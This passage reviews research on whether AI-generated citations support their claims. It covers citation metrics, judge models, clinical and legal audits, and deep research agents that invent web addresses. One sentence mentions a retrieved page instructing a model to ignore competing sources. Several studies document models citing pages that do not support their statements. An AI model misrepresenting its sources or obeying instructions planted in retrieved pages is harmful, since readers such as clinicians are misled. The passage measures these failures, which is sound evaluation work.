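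As a remedy, both papers suggest debate, in which another model looks for evidence against the claim. Menick and colleagues add that debate could help with negative claims, such as "No US president was ever an AI researcher". Such a claim is more credible if an opponent searches for a counterexample and can't find one.

### Newer methods

Later researchers have mostly tried to make citations more accurate without making answers worse. They often report citation F1, which combines citation recall (R), the share of claims that their citations fully support, with citation precision (P), the share of citations that support their claims:

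F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A system needs both to score well. Citing every passage after every sentence would raise recall but ruin precision.

VeriCite, the system that Qian and colleagues built, works in three stages:

1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five passages. An entailment model checks each statement against its cited passages, and the software deletes the ones that fail.
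2. The model considers each passage separately and, if it looks useful, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into a readable answer and keeps their citations.

VeriCite raised average citation F1 from 44–50 with plain instructions to 50–59 across five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its checking seems to matter most. In a test on one model and one dataset, removing the checking lowered F1 from 78 to 69 but barely changed the correctness of the answers.

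The entailment model, TRUE, is also the usual grader for this kind of test, so VeriCite's scores might simply reflect a fit to that grader. But when Qian and colleagues used the much larger model DeepSeek-R1 as the checker instead, F1 was 79, compared with 80 with TRUE on the same 200 questions. When the small model that wrote the answers also checked them, F1 was only 73. A separate, capable checker therefore appears to give a real improvement.

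On ELI5 questions, all five models scored one to two points lower on correctness with VeriCite than with plain instructions. The researchers suspect a weakness in how the system answers explanatory questions. Another possible cause is that the checker deletes correct statements that no single passage fully establishes.

*C²-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model represents citation markers. An ordinary model treats "[2]" as a generic symbol with only a weak connection to the second document. C²-Cite represents each marker by the average of the numbers that represent the words in its document. When the model is about to cite, it compares its internal state with these averages and picks the closest match. On Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, average citation F1 was 53, compared with 50 for the best earlier method. Correctness rose from 21 to 24. The rise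 in correctness is encouraging because training a model to cite can make its answers less correct, as Yu and colleagues found when they trained on the same data with and without citations.

Their comparison also included a method that selects evidence before writing, which scored an F1 of 24, while plain instructions scored 35. VeriCite also selects evidence before its final draft, and it easily beat plain instructions, so how well a method selects and checks evidence seems to matter more than the order of the steps. All these results come from small models, and current leading models probably need less help.

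Developers now offer citation as a built-in feature, such as Anthropic's *Citations*. A programmer supplies documents and turns citations on. The software splits the text into sentences, the model indicates which sentences support each claim, and the software returns their exact text and location. The location is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations point to real places in the supplied documents. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the feature had higher citation recall and precision than instructions alone to cite sources.

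The programmer Simon Willison compares the feature to "Deterministic Quoting", Matt Yeung's earlier technique in which software copies quotations directly from the source. Copying prevents invented quotes, but the model still chooses which sentences to quote and can choose the wrong ones. The feature also can't cite images, so a scanned formulary with no extractable text would produce no citations.

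### Whether the model used the source it cites

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it helped cause the model to write the statement. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

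A system that finds its sources after writing can't produce faithful citations in this sense. A model that cites as it writes might produce them, but it might also choose a source only because its words match the claim. GopherCite wrote each claim before its quote, and Menick and colleagues didn't try to ensure that the quote explained the claim.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite. They took short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", from the model's cited answers to real search questions. They then added each phrase to a different document, without any facts around it, and ran the question again. If the model now cited that document for the phrase, it had probably just matched the words.

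When the researchers planted a phrase in a randomly chosen document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which overstates the finding. The 57% is how often the model cited a document with a planted phrase in one condition, and nobody measured how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a page about the tallest penguins might also make the page look like genuine support. That explanation is less plausible for the randomly chosen documents.

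van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the cause. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured

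share of the effect restored = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers to start a citation rather than end the sentence.

One important signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the calculations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seemed to have marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that whether the model cites a source depends heavily on matching names.

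If so, a model might cite the formulary's passage on tavorine's side effects for a claim about its dose, just because both mention tavorine. But the evidence comes from one small model, tested mostly with a single document. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could rule them out by matching names. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

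A team can roughly test whether a number in a memo came from the page it cites. For example, it can change the limit for tavorine from 20 mg to 25 mg in a test copy of the formulary and ask for the memo again. If the new memo cites the changed page but still gives 20 mg, the number didn't come from that page. Reading the model's reasoning is less dependable, partly because it may not be available. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, explains that some models reason in hidden messages that users see only in summary, if at all.

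### What to ask of the model

Good instructions give the model something honest to do when it has no source. The prompt for VeriCite's first draft requires at least one citation in every sentence. That suits a test in which the passages should contain the whole answer, but in a memo it pushes the model to attach sources to inferences and remembered facts. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or cite itself. For the tavorine memo, the instructions could ask for these labels:

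| Where the claim comes from | How the memo should mark it |
|---|---|
| A document | "Maximum 20 mg a day", with the exact quote, its heading and a link |
| An inference | "Inferred: 15 mg twice a day would exceed this limit", with a citation for the limit |
| The model's memory | "From memory, no source found: patients usually take tavorine with food" |
| A search that found nothing | "No passage found on use in pregnancy", with the queries and the documents searched |
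| Evidence too weak to settle the question | "Unable to answer", with what is missing |

The model assigns these labels itself and can get them wrong. Van Dort and Heuss instructed a model to cite information from the document and leave facts from memory uncited, but it still missed some citations and added others that didn't belong. On harder questions with several documents, it cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of 6,808 cases, although some failures were formatting errors. Larger models should do much better, but an unlabeled claim may still come from memory.

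The *Model Spec*, a developer's rules for its own models, lists an incorrect medication dosage as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task. Its ways to reduce the harm include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It also gives no authority to instructions in web pages and other tool results, so the model shouldn't follow an instruction on a retrieved page to ignore competing sources. But this rule only covers instructions, so a false statement on the same page could still end up in the memo.

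Some of these rules are only defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, outlines a version in which "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the level that users and developers can override most easily. OpenAI lets even conversational context override a guideline, so a request for a short, confident memo might be enough to remove the caveats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It is still worth asking explicitly for the labels when they are needed.

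The required format can also reduce the number of citations. Anthropic warns that if a prompt asks only for JSON, a data format that programs read, the response may contain few or no citations. It recommends asking for one line per item and then checking that each item has both a value and a citation, since the feature guarantees neither. Software can check a memo in the same way and send back any claim that has neither a citation nor a label.

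## Measuring whether citations support the claims

A cited answer's score depends on what counts as support, how claims are counted and who judges them. Changing any of these can move the score by tens of percentage points.

### The "according to" test

The usual standard comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim is attributable to a source if a typical reader would agree with the sentence

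"According to [the source], [the claim]."

In one example, a source paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. A reader can properly say that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the paragraph never gives his age. The test therefore allows simple inferences, but it is less clear when an inference needs outside knowledge. A source that lists the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that they make up the trilogy.

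The claim also has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators first read each answer without its source and decide whether they understood it, because people who can see the source tend to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. The annotators then read the source and judged whether it supported everything in the answer. Misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail was enough to fail an answer.

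The test does not measure source quality, which Rashkin and colleagues treat separately, so a claim that repeats the outdated 40 mg limit from the 2019 formulary would pass.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, based the two parts of citation F1 on this test and used them to audit four AI search engines:

citation recall = fully supported claims ÷ all claims that need support

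citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

In their scheme, every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to some readers may be new to others.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count toward precision. Suppose a sentence states that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with one citation for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count. A partly supporting citation doesn't count if the citations together don't support the whole sentence, or if one of the others supports it alone.

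Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both scores with an entailment model. Write E(passages, claim) = 1 if the model finds that the passages establish the claim, and 0 otherwise. A claim counts toward recall if

E(all its cited passages, claim) = 1

One of its citations is irrelevant if

E(that passage alone, claim) = 0 and E(the other cited passages, claim) = 1

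A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't establish the claim on its own and removing it leaves the claim equally well supported. A citation counts toward precision if it isn't irrelevant and its claim is fully supported.

Both teams scored whole sentences, and Liu and colleagues note that linguists have no agreed definition of a single claim. A sentence with four facts, three of them supported by its citations, scores zero when scored whole but 75% when scored as four claims. *ALiiCE* (2024) also describes a problem with precision. When one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only the second half, sentence-level scoring marks the second citation as redundant, even if it sits beside the words it supports.

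### Scoring a 20-claim memo

Suppose the tavorine memo now has 20 claims and 22 citations, each with a quote, and a checker finds the following.

| Test | Claims that pass | Claims lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Is a claim | 20 | – |
| Has a citation | 18 | 2 |
| Has a quote that matches the source | 17 | 1 |
| Has at least partial support | 16 | 1 |
| Has full support | 11 | 5 |

Of the 22 citations, 17 support all or part of their claim. The scores are

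recall = 11 ÷ 20 = 55%

precision = 17 ÷ 22 = 77%

The nine claims that lower recall to 55% may still be true. Two have no citation, one has a quote that isn't in the source, one has an irrelevant quote, and five go beyond their quotes in some detail. An invented quote is far more worrying than an unsupported detail, but each lowers recall by five points. Recall also gives a claim about the maximum dose the same weight as one about the color of the tablets.

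The precision figure looks better partly because it ignores the two uncited claims. A memo with 20 claims and one good citation would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. The 77% is also generous because it counts every citation that supports part of its claim. Suppose 12 of the 17 belong to fully supported claims and the other five to partly supported ones. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, only the 12 count, and precision falls to 55%.

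Recall depends just as much on how partial support is counted. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for partial support, which would raise the memo's recall to (11 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 20, or about 68%. Full credit would raise it to 80%. Anyone told that 80% of a system's claims are supported should therefore check whether that figure includes partial support.

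A system can also score well on both measures without being useful. Gao and colleagues tried copying the top search result as the answer and citing that result. This earned almost perfect citation scores, so they also scored answers for correctness and fluency. A memo could likewise score 100% on both measures by copying and citing the formulary's page on side effects when the doctor had asked about the dose.

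### Checks in order of cost

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, on every citation:

1. **Does the source exist?** A program can look up the document's identifier or the case number.
2. **Does the quote match?** A program can search the source for the quoted words.
3. **Does the quote support the claim?** This takes judgment, from a person or a model.

A citation that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones. Simple matching can handle many of the checks. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks the reference lists that AI agents write, and string matching settled 94.1% of the entries' fields without a judge model. Reference lists suit this method unusually well because most fields have one correct value.

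In some subjects, checking a citation also requires checking whether the source applies. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, scores whether each cited authority exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies. In medicine, a report could correctly quote a real dosing rule for adults but wrongly apply it to a child.

### Entailment models and judge models

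Gao and colleagues used the entailment model TRUE, which VeriCite also used. It has 11 billion parameters and takes little compute to run, but its yes-or-no output can't show partial support, and several long passages together may exceed its input limit.

A judge model is a general language model given written instructions. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sentence and its cited passage, and told it to reply "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". The 2025 survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* describes using such judges in place of entailment models, but still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

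To validate a judge, people label a sample of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. Raw agreement between them can mislead. If 95% of the citations are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 95% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that approves everything scores 0.

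In *Verifiable by Construction*, a Johns Hopkins University study of clinical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with two people on 70 claims. The judge gave the same verdict as one of them on 64 claims, or 91.4%. Chance would have produced 39.6% agreement, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.396), or 0.86.

Other studies report a wide range of agreement between automated judges and human labels. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), three people labeled 200 samples for each of five kinds of judgment, and the judge's kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* had a kappa of 0.82. The entailment model that Gao and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.70 for citation recall but only 0.53 for citation precision, where partial support matters more.

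### How judges err

Thakur and colleagues made a much larger comparison and found weaker agreement. They collected about 11,000 human judgments on 45 entries to a 2024 competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems. When people judged from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 56% of the time (a kappa of about 0.33). When people saw GPT-4o's verdict first, agreement rose to 72%. The two groups judged different topics, but part of the rise probably came from people deferring to the model, which is a good reason to hide the model's verdicts from human judges during validation.

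GPT-4o rated support more leniently than people did. In the cases that people judged from scratch, it found no support in 18%, while people found none in 35%. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, missed details at the ends of sentences, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the claim.

The human judges made mistakes too. Another person re-judged a sample of the from-scratch group's disagreements with GPT-4o, and sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. Some of the original judges had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage. Others had approved claims that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed them.

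Still, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 entries in much the same order. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but unreliable on an individual citation, such as one that a prescription depends on.

Judge models can be more lenient or stricter than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and in 85% of their disagreements the model approved the claim and the researchers didn't. In the Johns Hopkins comparison, the judge model was stricter than the person in all six disagreements, possibly because it was instructed to choose the harsher verdict when uncertain.

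In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The table shows how the same checkers did on 208 scientific claims that people had labeled.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
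|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research agent | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers caught nearly all the bad citations, but they also rejected most of the good ones. Suppose a report has 100 citations and ten are bad. At these rates, GPT-4o would flag nine of the bad ones along with 49 good ones, while AttrScore would flag only nine good ones but miss about five bad ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that, with legal citations, false alarms add to the reviewer's work and misses give false reassurance.

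The checkers also flagged different citations. Among 300 citations from the AI-written answers, 60% to 80% of those flagged by one checker passed another. Two equally good systems may therefore have unsupported rates of 5% in one study and 15% in another, unless both studies used the same checker in the same way. These checkers are fairly old or small models, and results from current ones would probably match more often.

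One remedy is to use labeled examples to set the threshold for flagging citations. Goo and colleagues' method works for any checker that gives a numerical score. Suppose a team has 99 citations that people labeled unsupported. The team sorts them by score and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest. If new unsupported citations resemble the 99, each is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with them, so the chance of flagging it is at least 90%.

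Goo and colleagues set their threshold using claims paired with irrelevant passages from the right paper, which are easy to reject. The threshold caught 90% of these pairs but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim. A validation sample for the tavorine memo should therefore include harder cases, such as a paragraph on tavorine's usual dose cited for its dose in pregnancy.

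A team can also plant errors in good citations and count how many the judge catches. *Is this Citation on Point?* did this with legal citations, but its human annotators agreed that the altered citation was wrong in only 84% to 88% of cases, so some errors that a judge appears to miss may not be errors.

### How often quotes fully support clinical claims

The Johns Hopkins study shows shortcomings in the quotes. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 questions about preventing and treating heart disease, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. A model had written three questions from each of 74 subsections of four American clinical guidelines: a factual question, a patient case, and a question about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

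For retrieval, a model read short summaries of the guidelines' sections and chose which sections to use. It chose the section the question was based on 92% of the time, while the top five results included that section 80% of the time with embeddings and 73% with BM25. All 14 models received the same sections, so the differences between them come from how they wrote and quoted. Each was told to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quote to every claim.

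Zhang and colleagues then put the answers through what they call a claim funnel:

1. A model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether each claim has a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software looks for the quote in the cited section, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and dashes.
4. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the question, the claim and its matching quotes, and decides how much of the claim they support. The majority of three verdicts counts.

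The third step also accepts a quote with an ellipsis if the pieces appear in the section in the right order, which is a little risky. Suppose the formulary has the sentence "Adults with renal impairment should not exceed 20 mg a day; other adults may take up to 40 mg a day." The quote "Adults with renal impairment … may take up to 40 mg a day" would pass. Few of the quotes in the study used an ellipsis, but a hospital would do better to reject those that do.

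The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each step, for eight of the 14 models. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence was found in a later search.

| Model | Has a citation | Quote matches | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
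| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The weakest models often failed to cite or misquoted their sources. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. The stronger models almost always quoted exactly, and nearly all their failures were quotes that didn't fully support the claim. A program that only checked whether quotes matched the source would have passed 98% of the claims from Claude Opus 5, but the quotes fully supported 37.1%.

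A claim that its quote doesn't fully support may still be true. Across all 14 models, the judge found that only two of the 7,049 claims with a matching quote contradicted it. In about 87% of the shortfalls, the claim added details that the quote didn't mention. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. Most of the other shortfalls were overstatements, such as turning "may consider" into "should" or extending advice for one group of patients to everyone.

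Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details that need support. About 38% of Opus 5's quoted claims had full support, compared with 77% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, its share would have risen only to about 45%.

Most of the missing evidence was in sections that the models had already read. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for text covering the additions, and software confirmed that the text was there. This raised Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had mostly written things that the guidelines contain, but had quoted too little of them for a reader to check. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, because the same model found the extra text and decided that it was enough.

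Incomplete support was partly due to the original instruction to give a short quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Quotes became about 27% longer on average, which seems a small drawback. GPT-4.1 mini got worse overall because it attached fewer usable quotes.

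The exact percentages are uncertain. In two repeat runs with the original instructions, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure of 37% is the lowest of three. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also somewhat strict. Of the 30 claims it rated partly supported, one of the two human annotators rated four fully supported, though both annotators co-wrote the study. If that rate held for Opus 5, its score would be about 45% instead of 37%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the 14 models it judged, but two other judges still put GPT-5.4 far ahead of Opus 5.

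The test was also easier than real use in one important way, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. Models would probably do worse when the evidence is missing. The study measured only whether the citations supported the claims, not whether the answers were true or complete.

A team can also use the same search to add missing quotes before anyone reads the memo, though this won't fix every claim. Goo and colleagues built a tool that looks for a better passage whenever a citation fails, and most of the claims it correctly flagged had no support in any of the passages supplied. The tool leaves these claims in place and marks them as unverified so that a person can decide what to do with them.

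## Error rates in law, medicine and research reports

Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Researchers have since found much the same problem in audits of deep research agents, medical answers and legal tools. The 2023 numbers are mainly of historical interest, because those engines ran on models that are now more than three years old.

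Error rates in law, medicine and research reports often measure different things, so comparing them is risky. If 2% of a system's citations are wrong, independently of each other, about 18% of its answers with ten citations will contain at least one wrong citation, and an auditor could report either figure.

A model can invent a reference or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. Retrieval should mostly prevent invented references, because the system can copy the title or web address from its search results. It does much less to stop a model from misreading the source.

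### Invented references and dead links

A model that writes references from memory can get them wrong for the same reason it gets birthdays wrong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. That is about 0.1% of all the references checked, but the share for 2025 must be higher because the total includes other years. Invented references were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

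These figures don't show whether the authors' AI tools could search. For systems that can, web addresses offer a simple test, because a program can try to open each one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems that had answered 100 research questions. When an address didn't open, their software looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed, so they called the address stale. They classed the rest as hallucinated:

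invented addresses = addresses that don't open − stale addresses

The table gives the results for six of the ten systems, as shares of all the addresses each one cited.

| System | Doesn't open | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
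| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |

Four of OpenAI's search models produced roughly 110 dead links in total, and the archive had a copy of none of them. If the models had copied every address from search results, at least a few of the dead links should have pointed to old pages that had since disappeared. The models probably made up some addresses even though they could search.

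Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for simpler search systems. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because they tested only two and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems. The percentages are approximate because the study counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it.

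Dead links are easy to fix. The researchers gave three models an 83-line link checker and let them replace any links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a browser, 89% led to live pages or to pages that only blocked automated visits.

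The fix requires a model that can use the checker's results. The smaller GPT-5 nano ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link shows only that the page exists. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went further. They ran 14 models as deep research agents and put each citation through three tests:

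1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the claim?
3. Does the page support the specific facts in the claim?

A program ran the first test and a judge model ran the other two. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate the third test. The table shows the share of citations that passed each test for seven of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Same subject | Supports the facts |
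|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations supported the facts in the claim, although almost all of its links led to working pages on the right subject. Three open models did worse at the earlier stage of producing a report with usable citations, which they did for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

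Onweller and colleagues call the third measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the page supports a claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. Many of the failed claims could therefore be true.

The method is also strict in two ways. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If a model writes two sentences of its own reasoning and then a cited fact, the cited page must support all three. The judge also considers each citation separately, so a sentence that takes half its facts from one page and half from another could fail against both.

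Each model seems to have answered only 30 of the researchers' 130 questions. The share of questions that each model answered successfully is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and some of those percentages are impossible with 130 questions. This makes some comparisons hard to interpret, such as Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 23 points below the older Opus 4.5.

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited commercial products in August 2025 through the public websites that ordinary users see. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

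For each answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first marked which sources each statement cited. The second marked which sources actually supported it, according to GPT-5. Two of their eight measures come from comparing the grids:

citation accuracy = accurate citations ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = accurate citations ÷ all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

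In their example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and could have cited ten pairs accurately. Its citation accuracy is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Citation accuracy is similar to the measure called citation precision in earlier sections.

The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy in deep research systems, but its detailed results range from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for GPT-5 in deep research mode. GPT-5's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 test cases), so small differences between systems don't mean much.

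The paper reports that 97.5% of relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, but this figure looks doubtful. The mode averaged about six citations per answer, and 58% of them were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with almost no statements being supported. In the same results, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% for three of the seven systems. This is unlikely to happen by chance with two separate measures, so there may be an error in the calculations.

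DeepTRACE also measured whether answers to debate questions included both sides. GPT-5's deep research mode gave only one side in 55% of its answers, and Copilot's Think Deeper mode did so in 95%. A reader could confirm that every citation in a one-sided answer is accurate and still not learn that there was evidence for the other side.

DeepTRACE tested OpenAI's finished product, while the later audit put the model into the researchers' own agent and used a different judge and different rules for matching sentences to citations. The drop from GPT-5's 79% in DeepTRACE to GPT-5.4's 48% in the later audit therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

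The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 audit by Haus Research of 1,826 Perplexity citations for claims about technology companies. About 35% led to pages that wouldn't open or that contained none of the cited figures. This result is more recent but less certain, because it combines dead links with unsupported claims and is reported by a website that exists to document AI's failings.

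### Whether more searching makes citations worse

To test whether agents cite better when they do more research, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls. The table shows the share of citations that supported the facts in the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
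| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 22. The paper reports the average drop as "about 42%", meaning percentage points. At every level, at least 92% of the links still opened and led to relevant pages.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That's plausible, but longer research also changes what the model writes. After reading two pages, an agent can do little except repeat them, but after 50 it will probably write sentences that combine several pages. This study's judge checks one citation at a time, so it would fail many of those sentences.

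The size of the drop is also uncertain. The results don't include the number of citations behind each percentage, and some samples may be small, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but at most 37% in this test with limits of 100 or 150 calls.

DeepTRACE's results partly conflict with these findings. The table compares each product's citation accuracy in its ordinary search mode and its deeper research mode.

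| Product | Ordinary search | Deeper research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Bing Copilot | 65.8% | 62.1% |

In the first three products, the deeper mode listed more sources and cited them more accurately. Copilot's deeper mode listed slightly fewer sources than its ordinary mode and cited them slightly less accurately. But a second You.com research agent, ARI, listed about 199 sources per answer, and only 39% of its citations were accurate.

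These results suggest that more searching can harm citations but doesn't have to, and that a lot depends on how the system turns its search results into text. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, an agent that chose its own searches did slightly worse than a single search, which is consistent with this.

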